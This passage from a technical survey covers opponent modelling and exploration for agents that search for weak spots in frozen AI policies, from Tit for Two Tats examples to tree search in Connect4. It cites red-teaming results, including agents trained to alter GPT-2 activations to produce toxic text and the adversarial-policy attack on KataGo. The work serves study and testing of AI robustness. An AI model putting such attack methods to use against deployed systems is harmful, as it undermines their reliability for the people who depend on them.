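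$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

The basic training objective contains only Q-values. The encoding of the opponent improves only when a better encoding leads to better Q-values.

He and colleagues tested DRON on a football game on a grid of 6 by 9 squares. The opponent followed fixed rules but chose an attacking or a defensive mode at random before each game. Late in training, the simpler version averaged 0.660 a game and the mixture 0.675, compared with 0.616 for an ordinary deep Q-network. Separate tests against each mode show where the gain came from:

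| Agent | Against the attacking mode | Against the defensive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network, trained on the attacking mode only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Q-network, trained on the defensive mode only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Q-network, trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined encodings | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

All of the improvement was against the attacking mode, where DRON came close to the specialist's score.

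The other test was quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players buzz in when they think they know the answer. He et al. used the logged play of 3,610 people, some of whom buzzed early and some late. The ordinary Q-network averaged 0.95, the simpler version of DRON 1.04 and the mixture 1.29. Training the encoding to predict the opponent's buzzing as well raised the simpler version to 1.34 but lowered the mixture to 1.00. On football, the same addition had tiny effects in the same directions.

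Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, built explicit prediction into the design. Their network, DPIQN, splits into two branches. One branch learns features that predict the opponent's next action, and the network multiplies these features into the other branch, which computes the Q-values. The prediction branch trains on what Hong and colleagues call the policy inference loss, $L_{PI}$. They write it as an entropy plus a divergence, but the observed action is a single definite move with zero entropy, so it reduces to the cross-entropy given earlier. The total loss is

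$$L = \frac{L_Q}{\sqrt{L_{PI}}} + L_{PI}$$

where $L_Q$ is the usual loss for the Q-values. At first the network can only guess among the game's five actions, so $L_{PI}$ is about 1.6 and the Q-values get a weight of 0.79. By the time $L_{PI}$ has fallen to 0.1, their weight is 3.2. The network therefore concentrates on predicting the opponent first and on exploiting it later.

On a very similar football game with raw pixel input, DPIQN averaged 0.999 and an ordinary deep Q-network averaged −0.063. Hong and colleagues then let the opponent switch modes every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training. DPIQN still averaged 0.909, and a recurrent version, which carries a memory from step to step, averaged 0.947.

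The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the prediction loss. An ordinary Q-network trained by He and colleagues had scored 0.616, although its input was the players' coordinates rather than pixels. And when Hong and colleagues trained DPIQN with and without the prediction loss, every version ended up at about 0.8 in training, though the full version got there much faster. Much of the gap between 0.999 and −0.063 may therefore come from the network's architecture.

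In theory, modeling a fixed target should mainly speed up learning. He and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning suffices against a fixed policy. The football opponent is a partial exception because it has a hidden mode that an agent can infer only from past play. If a frozen target has nothing hidden, a model of it can't raise the best achievable score, but it can help the searching agent reach that score sooner. The model can also replace the target in simulated play. DRON's basic version can't be used this way because it never outputs a move, as DPIQN's prediction branch does.

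### Newer designs

Recent systems have kept the prediction branch but changed what it predicts. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender for a computer network, with one output that predicts the attacker's next action and another that predicts which machine it will attack. The attacker's true choices serve only as training labels, so the defender doesn't need them as input when it acts. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), the model takes a candidate action as an extra input and predicts the other player's response to it. This suits a search for weak spots because the searching agent needs to predict how the target would respond to actions the searcher hasn't yet tried.

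Other methods compress the play so far into an embedding, a short list of numbers from which a second network can predict something about the opponent. Researchers have trained embeddings to predict the opponent's next action, its current observation, or a future state of the game. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for each of these and a fourth for the agent's own future rewards, and let the agent learn how to mix them. Each encoder used alone did poorly in at least one of four games. The mixture matched or beat all of them in three games and lost to only one of them in the fourth, a tiny version of poker. An existing method that predicts future states did worse than using no opponent model in one version of a chase game where the agent couldn't see everything.

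Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied a game in which two players with limited sight race to collect food on a grid. Their model is a transformer, a network that processes sequences, and it outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading. A Q-network takes the map as an extra input. On the map with scattered food, where training went well, this agent earned 95% to 99.9% of an even share against the opponent it had trained on, while the same Q-network without the model earned 77% to 88%. Setting the predicted map to zero after training turned a lead of 0.64 food items into a deficit of 0.47 when sight was shortest, so the agent was clearly using the predictions. (Zeros are also an unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop.)

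The lead almost disappeared against an opponent that shadowed the agent to deny it food. Petran and Edelkamp explain that such an opponent's goal is the agent itself, so predicting the goal gives the agent no new information. They did only three training runs per setting, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The order of training also mattered. When the model and the Q-network started from scratch together, the early predictions were noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered, so Petran and Edelkamp trained the model on recorded games first.

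*L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a base policy against many automatically generated opponents until it can adapt to a new one in a few gradient steps. The researchers avoid modelling the opponent explicitly because, they argue, explicit models need more data than an agent can usually collect. Their method requires more work before the agent meets its target, since the training opponents have to be varied and hard to exploit. The searching agent also ends up with a policy that beats the target but no predictor that it could use to look for other weak spots.

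### Reading the target's internal state

A developer who owns the target can give the searching agent the target's internal state directly. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much this helps in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each and froze them. They then trained searching agents against these targets, also for 50 million steps, with four levels of access:

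- only the state of the game;
- the game plus the target's action probabilities and its estimate of its own future reward;
- the game plus the activations of the last shared layer of the target's network;
- all of the above.

The target's action probabilities show what it is likely to do in the current step. Its reward estimate is roughly the negative of the searching agent's, so the searching agent does not have to learn one from scratch. The activations contain the information that the target's network has computed about the situation.

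All three kinds of extra access led to faster learning and better final results. The searching agents that could read activations did as well after 5 million steps as the agents without internal access did after 50 million. The improvement over agents without access had a p-value of 0.006 for action probabilities and reward estimates, 0.00001 for activations, and 0.00002 for everything together. Adding the probabilities and reward estimates to the activations made little difference, which is unsurprising, since the target computes both from those activations.

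A perfect model of the target's actions would supply the action probabilities but not the activations, which helped most, so a searching agent that uses a learned action model only as an extra input probably can't match one with full access. Casper and colleagues suggest learning a model of the target from outside as future work. The activations may be so useful partly because they show when the target is in an unfamiliar situation. Gleave and colleagues found that their trained blockers produced significantly different activations in the target than normal opponents did. In the running example, the internal state would be a counter of recent defections, and adding it to the one-round model would make its predictions perfect.

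The advantage was smaller when Casper and colleagues trained searching agents to alter the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it produced toxic text. Agents that could read the activations learned faster, but those that couldn't scored about the same by the end of training. Evidence is mixed on whether training against these attacks makes agents more robust. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman), an earlier version of the study, reported a benefit, but the later version found no clear improvement over training against ordinary attackers. Searching without internal access isn't always slow, since Gleave and colleagues' attackers needed less than 3% of the training steps that their targets had used.

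### How accurate the model has to be

A learned model of a deep policy will contain errors, and how much they matter depends on how the searching agent uses the model. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, tested this in Ground War, a simple strategy game in which armies move among 8 to 10 connected sites. The opponent followed fixed rules and attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by 10 to 1. They gave two planning methods a model of this opponent and varied the model's attack threshold, from 1 to 10, and its rule for when to retreat. They ran 2,000 games with each of the 100 resulting models.

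One method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. The other, an evolutionary planner, makes random changes to a plan of up to four actions and keeps those that improve the simulated result. The evolutionary planner benefited from the model only when it was nearly right, with a threshold of 9 or 10. With a lower threshold, the planner did better with no model, which in this game meant assuming the opponent would never move. Tree search did better with any of the models than with none.

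A tournament with 500 games per pairing shows the effect of modeling the wrong opponent. Both models in this table assume the 10-to-1 opponent, and the figures are percentages of games won.

| Planner | Against the 10-to-1 opponent | Against a 3-to-1 opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary, with the model | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Evolutionary, no model | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| Tree search, with the model | 56.6 | 52.2 |
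| Tree search, no model | 49.6 | 53.4 |

With the wrong model, the evolutionary planner lost almost 8 points and tree search lost about 1, a drop that could easily be chance. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner is affected more because it relies on predictions several moves ahead. But a wrong model still hurt its performance when they shortened its plans to a single action, so that reliance explains only part of the difference. Over the whole tournament, the best version of tree search used no fixed opponent model and chose the opponent's simulated moves by tree search as well. That is a reasonable default for a capable, unknown opponent, but an agent searching for a target's particular mistakes needs a model that makes the same mistakes.

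Learned models have a further problem that these hand-written ones don't show. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out that a cloned policy may reproduce an expert's games perfectly and still be fragile in positions that those games don't include. An opponent can steer the clone into such a position and then beat it. A searching agent that plans against a clone of its target may do this, and find a line of play that beats the clone but not the target.

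Such errors are hard to detect from average accuracy. If the learner defects at random in 5% of rounds, the one-round model of Tit for Two Tats correctly predicts the target's most likely move in 99.75% of the rounds in its data. Yet a learner that plans with this model always defects, which earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. The wrong predictions all come after the learner has defected twice in a row, which is the case in only one round in 400 of the data but in almost every round of the plan. A model with two rounds of memory can represent the target's rule, but 1,000 rounds of the same kind of data would include only two or three examples of the target retaliating.

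## Using the model's uncertainty to decide what to try

A searching agent can seek out more of those examples instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. If it also tracks how certain its model's predictions are, it can steer play into the situations where they are least certain. Against Tit for Two Tats, it would defect twice in a row early on to see how the opponent replies.

*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) combines an agent that learns a model of its rival with a strategy for exploring the rival's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent did better than agents that never adapted and reinforcement learning agents, and exploring improved its results significantly. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) replaces the single model with a probability distribution over several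 models, all consistent with the opponent's past play. The agent judges each action by how much it will add, in the long run, to both its payoff and its knowledge of the opponent. In the same game, this method beat the other exploration methods they tried.

### What one test is worth

Suppose the searching agent has narrowed the target down to Tit for Tat or Tit for Two Tats, each with probability one half, and both sides have cooperated so far. The agent can tell the two apart by defecting once and then cooperating while it watches the reply.

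If the target plays Tit for Tat, the agent earns 4 and then 0, where steady cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. It loses 2 points in total, and both sides cooperate again from the third round. If the target plays Tit for Two Tats, the agent earns 4 and then 3, and it can go on alternating for half a point a round more than cooperation earns. With $n$ rounds left, including the test, the expected gain is

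$$\tfrac12 \times 0.5\,n \;-\; \tfrac12 \times 2 \;=\; 0.25\,n - 1$$

so the test pays when more than 4 rounds remain. The gains really come in whole points, one for each defection, but an exact count gives the same threshold. With three or four rounds left the test breaks even, and with five it gains half a point on average.

The threshold depends on how likely the weak spot is. If the probability of Tit for Two Tats is $p$, the test is worth running when $n > 4(1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.1$, the threshold is 36 rounds. It also depends on the payoffs. Under Axelrod's payoffs, where a lone defector gets 5, the test loses 1 point against Tit for Tat and gains 1 point a round against Tit for Two Tats, so at even odds it is worth running with two rounds left. The calculation holds only if the target forgives a defection. If the target never cooperated again, the agent would lose 2 points in almost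 every remaining round.

An agent that ignores its own future learning would not run this test. It would calculate that alternating earns 2 a round against Tit for Tat and 3.5 against Tit for Two Tats, an average of 2.75, and it would keep cooperating, which earns 3. The test is worthwhile only because the agent can change its play after seeing the reply.

### Planning over beliefs

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put this reasoning into a general formula. Their agent keeps one set of beliefs about how the game works and another about the other players' strategies. Write $\xi$ for both sets together, along with the current state and the relevant history. Leaving out uncertainty about the rewards, the value of an action $a$ is

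$$Q(a,\xi) = \sum_b \Pr(b \mid \xi) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid a, b, \xi)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a', \xi')\right]$$

where $b$ is the other player's action and $\xi'$ is what the agent will believe after seeing the result. This is an ordinary Q-value with a belief in place of a state. The formula has no separate exploration term, because information raises the value of an action through the better choices the agent can make from $\xi'$. In the running example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent should test if it puts the probability of Tit for Two Tats above 24%.

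Solving the formula exactly is infeasible in all but tiny problems. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes a round, so looking ten rounds ahead means considering about a million histories. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two shortcuts. In the first, the agent looks one step ahead and values each resulting belief as if it would learn nothing more. The second adapts an idea that *Model Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, 1999) developed for single agents. The agent samples a few models from its beliefs, solves each one, and calculates how much it would gain by learning the true value of each action. The gain is zero unless knowing that value would change the agent's choice. The agent adds the average gain to the action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest total.

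The same reasoning explains the test defection. The agent gains half a point a round if it learns that the target plays Tit for Two Tats, and nothing if the target plays Tit for Tat. If the two strategies are equally likely, the information is worth an average of 0.25 points a round, compared with an expected loss of 1 point from the test.

Both shortcuts are slow. The one-step lookahead took up to 25 times as long to select actions as the simpler learning methods in the comparison. Both can also miss better outcomes. In one experiment, two players in a cooperative game earned 10 each if they coordinated on either of two risky choices, lost 20 each if they picked different risky choices, and earned 2 each if they coordinated on a safe choice. In 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.95, the one-step lookahead settled on a risky pair 14 times and on the safe pair 16 times. Three rival algorithms,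 designed to find the best outcome regardless of losses during the search, found it in almost every run but earned much less in the process.

A developer testing a frozen target in a simulator would probably prefer the rivals' behaviour, because the developer needs to limit the number of games, not the points lost during the search. A searching agent that counts its losses as it learns may therefore explore too little for this purpose.

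### How well belief planning works in the prisoner's dilemma

*Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Won and colleagues, 2012) made belief planning more practical by limiting the number of candidate models. Before play begins, the agent draws $K$ models at random from its prior beliefs. It then computes a policy that does well on average over those models, taking into account what it will learn during play.

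They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Each opponent had four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of moves in the previous round. The agent knew this structure but not the probabilities. The table gives average total rewards over 300 rounds against 1,000 random opponents.

| Agent | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Best response, with the opponent's probabilities known | 943 |
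| Omega Tit for Tat, a hand-written tournament winner | 936 |
| Belief planning, 1,000 hypotheses | 928 |
| Belief planning, 250 hypotheses | 918 |
| Q-learning | 842 |
| Tit for Tat | 661 |

With 1,000 hypotheses, belief planning closed about 85% of the gap between Q-learning and an agent that knew its opponent from the start. That figure is based on averages, and some individual results were bad. Against one opponent, belief planning earned 596 while Q-learning earned 659. The method's guarantee covers average performance over the prior, but an agent looking for weak spots usually has one particular opponent to beat. That opponent may not be among the hypotheses. Tit for Two Tats, for example, is excluded because it needs two rounds of memory.

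Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows what happens when the hypotheses are too sparse. An agent moves along a chain of five states, and its actions sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect. When only the two slip probabilities were unknown, the agent earned 3,618 out of a possible 3,677 using 1,000 hypotheses. When it had to learn all 40 transition probabilities, it earned 1,646, barely more than the 1,560 of Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration. Adding the true probabilities to the hypotheses raised the total to 3,638. So the agent could explore well enough, but none of its original hypotheses was close to the true probabilities.

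An agent that never explored on purpose and played the best policy for its current average model earned 3,078 on the harder version. On the easier version it earned 3,257, well below belief planning.

A neural network that models a target may have millions of weights, so none of a thousand random networks would resemble the target. Deep methods therefore have to get their hypotheses by training on data, or work without a list of hypotheses.

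### Optimism about the untried

The R-max algorithm needs no list. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, have the agent start with a model that is deliberately too hopeful. Until the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at least $K$ times, the model contains a fictitious reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the observed reward} & \text{if } n(s,a) \ge K \\ R_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

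Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in the game. In the model, an action that has been tried too few times also leads to an imaginary state that gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ at every step, forever. The agent always follows the best plan in this model. If the plan keeps to familiar actions, it is nearly as good as the best plan in the real game. Otherwise, it is likely to lead the agent to try an unfamiliar action and learn from the result. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent reaches near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

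With $K = 1$ and ties broken in favour of cooperating, an agent playing against Tit for Two Tats tries all six combinations of state and action within nine rounds. It earns 27 points in those rounds, the same as steady cooperation would have earned. It then earns 0 for one round to get the target cooperating again, and from then on it alternates between defecting and cooperating. The epsilon-greedy agent described earlier took twice as long, on average, to defect for the first time.

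The proof uses a far larger $K$. For a game with 3 states, a maximum reward of 4, a planning horizon of 10 rounds and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 110 billion tries per action. If the target always responds the same way, one try per action is enough, so a practical threshold can be much lower.

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed the algorithm for zero-sum games against an adversary who may do anything. In that form, the agent learns the rules and then plays for the best result it can guarantee, rather than trying to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. To search for weak spots, one would treat the frozen target as part of the environment, as in the example above.

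Counting tries doesn't work directly in large games, where almost every position is new. The agent instead needs some measure of whether it can already predict what will happen next from its experience in other positions.

### Disagreement between models

One such measure comes from training several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, the networks end up making similar predictions. Elsewhere they tend to differ. For $M$ agent models, the disagreement in situation $s$ is

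$$D(s) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(\hat\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_b p(b)\log_2 p(b)$ is the entropy of a set of probabilities, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

Suppose one network predicts Tit for Tat's moves and the other predicts Tit for Two Tats'. After a single defection, the first assigns probability 1 to retaliation, while the second assigns probability 1 to cooperation. Their average is fifty-fifty, so the disagreement is 1 bit. In every other row of the running example's table, they agree and the disagreement is zero. The disagreement is also zero if the target plays randomly but both networks have learned the right probabilities, so a well-trained ensemble doesn't steer exploration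 toward situations just because the target's moves there are random.

The deep learning methods MAX (2019) and Plan2Explore (2020) apply this idea to environment models. MAX compares the distributions that the networks predict for the next state, while Plan2Explore uses the variance of their predictions about a compressed version of the next observation. Both plan inside the learned model, so the agent can aim for situations where the networks disagree strongly, even if it has never visited them.

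Training and running an ensemble of five separate networks takes about five times as much compute as one network, though less if the networks share most of their layers. A more serious problem is that the networks can agree because they share the same gap in their data. If the searching agent has always cooperated, all five networks may confidently predict that the target will cooperate even after a defection, and their disagreement will be close to zero at the weak spot. Some random play at the beginning makes this less likely.

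In *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate exploration policy inside a learned model to seek situations where the model was uncertain. Their method needed up to 20 times less experience on three cooperative communication tasks. But their exploration policy controlled the whole team. A searching agent controls only its own side, so it can reach a situation only if the target's moves allow it.

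### Information gain and posterior sampling

Information gain measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Sparse reward processes*, gives the standard definition, which for a finite list of candidate models is

$$G = \sum_\nu \xi(\nu) \sum_x P_\nu(x) \log_2 \frac{P_\nu(x)}{P_\xi(x)}$$

where $\xi(\nu)$ is the probability of model $\nu$, $P_\nu(x)$ is the probability it gives to observation $x$, and $P_\xi(x)$ is the average over all the models. For the test defection, each candidate gives its own reply a probability of 1 and the average gives it one half, so the gain is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. That equals the disagreement calculated above. The two formulas always match for a single observation if the agent regards the networks in its ensemble as equally likely candidates.

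VIME, a deep learning method from 2016, estimates information gain without an ensemble. Its environment model stores a mean and a spread for every weight instead of a single number. After each step, the method updates this distribution and gives the agent a bonus that grows with how much the distribution changed. Storing the spreads doubles the number of parameters, and the extra update makes every step slower. The agent also receives the bonus only after the step, so it has to come across an informative situation, or a similar one, before the bonus can encourage it to return.

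Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores without calculating a bonus. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model at random according to its current beliefs and plays the best policy for that model until the episode ends. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. If Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats are equally likely, the agent draws Tit for Two Tats half the time and starts to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which reveals the target's strategy in the second round. But if the target is playing Tit for Tat and the agent keeps alternating, it earns only 20 points in a ten-round episode instead of 30. A version that drew again as soon as the target contradicted its guess would lose only 2 points.

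The agent only makes moves that are part of the best policy for some candidate model. This keeps it from running pointless tests, but it also rules out moves that are useful only for the information they reveal. With deep networks, most of the computation goes into finding a good policy for each newly drawn model, which can take a whole reinforcement learning run. Vashishtha's agent, described earlier, avoids this by drawing Q-functions, which determine a policy directly. Another shortcut is to draw one member of an ensemble.

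### Curiosity about the game, the target and its weaknesses

All these methods leave open what the agent should be uncertain about. A searching agent in a football simulator could explore how the ball bounces, how the target's goalkeeper reacts to a cross, or whether a particular cross will lead to a goal. The first is curiosity about the environment, and the second is curiosity about the target. The third is the search for a predicted weakness. With separate environment and agent models, the agent can give each its own weight and choose the plan with the highest

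$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta_E\, G_E + \beta_T\, G_T$$

where $G_E$ and $G_T$ are the expected information gains about the environment and the target. When the rules are already known, $G_E$ is zero. A system that instead trains one model of everything that happens next can't separate the two, and may spend most of its effort on the ball.

Optimism can waste effort in a similar way. Loftin, Saha and colleagues show in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that in zero-sum games it can lead a learner to spend time on parts of the game that don't matter for good play.

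Curiosity about the target can be wasteful too. Suppose the searching agent knows the target plays either Tit for Two Tats or a variant that also cooperates once after every fifth defection in a row. Defecting five times would reveal which one it plays and yield 1 bit of information, just like the test defection. But it would earn 11 points, compared with 18 for alternating over the same five rounds, and the answer wouldn't change what the agent should do, because alternating is the best response to both. Disagreement and information gain don't distinguish this useless bit from the useful one, but value-of-information methods do, because they count only information that changes the agent's choice.

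The weight $\beta_T$ sets how many points the agent will give up for each bit of information about the target. Over its two rounds, the test defection loses 2 points against Tit for Tat and gains 1 against Tit for Two Tats, an average loss of half a point if the two strategies are equally likely. An agent that looks only two rounds ahead therefore runs the test if $\beta_T$ is above 0.5. If the probability of Tit for Two Tats is only 1 in 20, the average loss rises to 1.85 points and the expected information gain falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so $\beta_T$ has to exceed about 6.5. The exploration rules lead to quite different choices in that case, as the table shows for an agent with 20 rounds left in each episode.

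| Rule | Tit for Two Tats has an even chance | Tit for Two Tats has one chance in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full lookahead over beliefs | Tests | Doesn't test; needs more than 76 rounds |
| Optimism (assumes the most profitable candidate) | Tests | Tests |
| Posterior sampling | Tests in half of episodes | Tests in one episode in 20 |
| Information bonus | Tests if a bit is worth over 0.5 points | Tests if a bit is worth over 6.5 points |

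The right-hand column is closer to testing a well-trained target, where any particular weakness is unlikely. Full lookahead gives the right answer for a player whose losses count. For a developer in a simulator, the test takes two rounds of play whatever the score, so optimism or a large bonus makes more sense. With thousands of unlikely weaknesses to check, posterior sampling has the advantage of testing the more likely ones more often.

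A developer can also work in two stages, first setting the reward to zero and studying the target, then searching for ways to beat it. Dimitrakakis analyses such a two-stage problem, in which an adversary chooses the agent's task after the first stage. Collecting as much information as possible in the first stage minimises a bound on the agent's expected loss in the second. This suits a developer who doesn't yet know which failures will matter. However, finding the policy that collects the most information is as hard as solving the full belief-planning problem.

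### A bonus that fades

When reward does count, the right weight for the bonus falls over time. In the running example at even odds, learning the target's policy provides one bit of information, which is worth 0.25 points for each round left after the test. That bit is worth 10 points with 40 rounds left and nothing at the end of the game.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng et al., 2026) uses a fading bonus of this kind. Its agent, HORIZON, plays Lux AI Season 3, where two teams steer spaceships around a map that each team can only partly see, over a series of five matches. Before the first match, the game randomly draws settings such as how much gas clouds reduce vision and which hidden tiles score points. These settings stay the same for all five matches, so what an agent learns in the first can help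 it in the other four.

HORIZON keeps a probability distribution over the hidden settings and, for each candidate tile, a probability that it scores. In match $k$, the bonus for each step is

$$\beta_1(k)\,[\text{fall in entropy, settings}] + \beta_2(k)\,[\text{fall in entropy, tiles}]$$

and both weights decline in equal steps from a maximum in the first match to a minimum in the fifth. Because the bonus depends on the change in entropy, any rise in uncertainty counts against the agent. It can't profit within a match by forgetting something and learning it again. The bonus rewards confidence whether or not the belief is right, so Shih and colleagues also train the beliefs against the true settings, which the simulator supplies.

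HORIZON uses a separate classifier to estimate which of four styles the opponent plays (aggressive, defensive, territorial or economic) and updates the estimate between matches. It then uses these probabilities to mix four policies, one for each style. Shih and colleagues describe HORIZON as explicitly inferring the opponent's style, but they report no figures for the classifier's accuracy. The agent's deliberate exploration is driven by curiosity about the environment, and it gets no bonus for finding out the opponent's style.

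They removed parts of the agent one at a time and played 500 series of five matches with each version. The last column is the win rate in the fifth match minus the win rate in the first.

| Version | Match win rate | Gain from first to fifth match |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Without the information bonus | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Without the mixture of policies for opponent styles | 0.68 | 0.14 |
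| Without separate memories for the match and the series | 0.63 | 0.07 |

Removing the bonus halved the improvement over a series, while removing the opponent-style policies barely changed it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning the game's settings. Shih and colleagues give no error bars. With 500 series per version, a difference of 0.08 in the last column is only about two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

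Extending the bonus to the opponent would require adding a term for the decrease in entropy of the classifier's four probabilities. If the styles start out equally likely, identifying the right one would add 2 bits to the bonus. But even knowing the style with certainty would describe the opponent only coarsely. An aggressive player and a copy of it with one fatal weakness would fall into the same class, so an agent searching for weaknesses would need a bonus for learning how the opponent acts in particular situations.

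## Planning against the model to find a winning response

A searching agent that can predict the target's moves still has to find a line of play that beats the target. The three-row table is enough against Tit for Two Tats, but in Connect4, Go or poker the agent has to choose which continuations to examine. This is usually done with Monte Carlo tree search, which one of the two planners in the Ground War experiment used.

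### Tree search in four steps

The tree starts with only the current position. Each simulation then has four steps:

1. Selection: the search picks a move, then a reply, and so on down the tree, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: it adds that position.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the position is. Older programs play random moves to the end of the game, while newer ones use a neural network.
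4. Backup: it carries the estimate back up the path, updating the average result and the visit count of every move along the way.

The agent repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and then plays the move with the most visits.

The selection step determines where the effort goes. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, use the PUCT formula from the game program AlphaZero. At each position $s$, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest

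$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far for the player whose turn it is, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ is a constant. The prior $P$ is a first guess at how promising each move is, usually from a neural network.

Suppose $c = 1$ and a position has 25 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and an average result of 0.5 over 24 visits. Move B has a prior of 0.2 and a single result of 0.3. A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.8, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. If the second result is also 0.3, B's score falls to 0.64 and the search returns to A.

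Programs of this kind improve through expert iteration. The agent plays games using tree search, and a network learns to imitate the search's choices and predict the results. The improved network then gives the search better priors and evaluations in the next round of games.

### Putting the target into the tree

On the opponent's turns, ordinary tree search looks for the reply that is best for the opponent. With enough simulations, it settles on moves that hold up against perfect play. An agent looking for a target's weak spots needs moves that work against that particular target, and these may be quite different.

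Suppose the searching agent can choose between a safe move, which wins half the time however the target replies, and a trap. The trap wins 10% of the time if the target replies correctly and 90% of the time if it blunders. Ordinary search assumes the correct reply, values the trap at 0.1 and plays safe. If the search instead draws the target's replies from a model that predicts a blunder 80% of the time, the trap is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The search then spends most of its simulations on the trap and favours similar positions deeper in the tree. It therefore steers towards positions that this target mishandles, including ones that a perfect opponent would win easily.

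A more cautious option is to use the model only as the prior $P$ on the target's turns. The search then tries the target's likely replies first, but shifts to others if they turn out better for the target. In the example, with $c = 1$ and untried replies valued at 0, the first five simulations of the trap all follow the blunder. Only nine of the first hundred do, and the trap's estimated value drops to about 0.17. A long search therefore discards a mistake that the target really makes.

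### A test in Connect4

Hernandez and colleagues nevertheless chose the cautious option of using the model as a prior in their method, BRExIt (Best Response Expert Iteration). They argue that a search that treats the model's moves as fixed finds replies tailored so closely to the model that they are brittle, especially when the model is imperfect. With a prior, the search can still improve on the predicted moves, which gives the network more robust examples to learn from.

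Hernandez and colleagues trained agents to beat three fixed opponents at Connect4. Two were frozen copies of an agent trained by PPO, taken after 200,000 and 600,000 games, and the third picked one of these copies at random for each game. Each run lasted 48 hours. They report 280 runs in total, although seven variants trained ten times against each of three opponents would make 210. They compare methods by the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method ends with a higher win rate than a run of another.

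| Comparison | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|
| Search with the opponent's true policy, over ordinary expert iteration | Over 97% |
| Search with a learned opponent model, over ordinary expert iteration | Over 91% |
| Search with the true policy, over search with a learned model | 77% |
| Ordinary expert iteration, over opponent prediction without search | 80% |

These figures measure how reliably one method beats another, but not by how much. Still, the learned model captured the opponent's behavior well enough to help in nearly every comparison.

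In the last row, the network learned to predict the opponent's moves, but the search did not use the predictions. This performed worse than not predicting them. The result contrasts with DPIQN, where a prediction branch sped up learning, and with earlier work on Go that reported a modest benefit. In this experiment, at least, predicting the opponent helped only when the agent planned with the predictions.

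The researchers also compared opponent models trained on the opponent's full action probabilities with models trained only on the moves it made. The first group predicted the opponent better, but the agents that searched with them did not win significantly more often. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it involved the variant that doesn't use the model in its search. Each comparison had six runs on each side, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result is encouraging for a searching agent that can only watch its target play.

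A target's match record can be a poor guide to how hard it is to beat by planning. The 600,000-game copy usually beat the 200,000-game copy, but ordinary tree search needed 95 simulations per move to win 80% of its games against the earlier copy and only 79 against the later one. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the earlier copy's more random play disrupts shallow plans.

### The attack on KataGo

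In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used a search that takes the target's replies from a model of the target. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive its move probabilities, but could not read its weights. Because they used this network as the agent model and did not have to learn one, their results don't show how well a learned model would do in its place.

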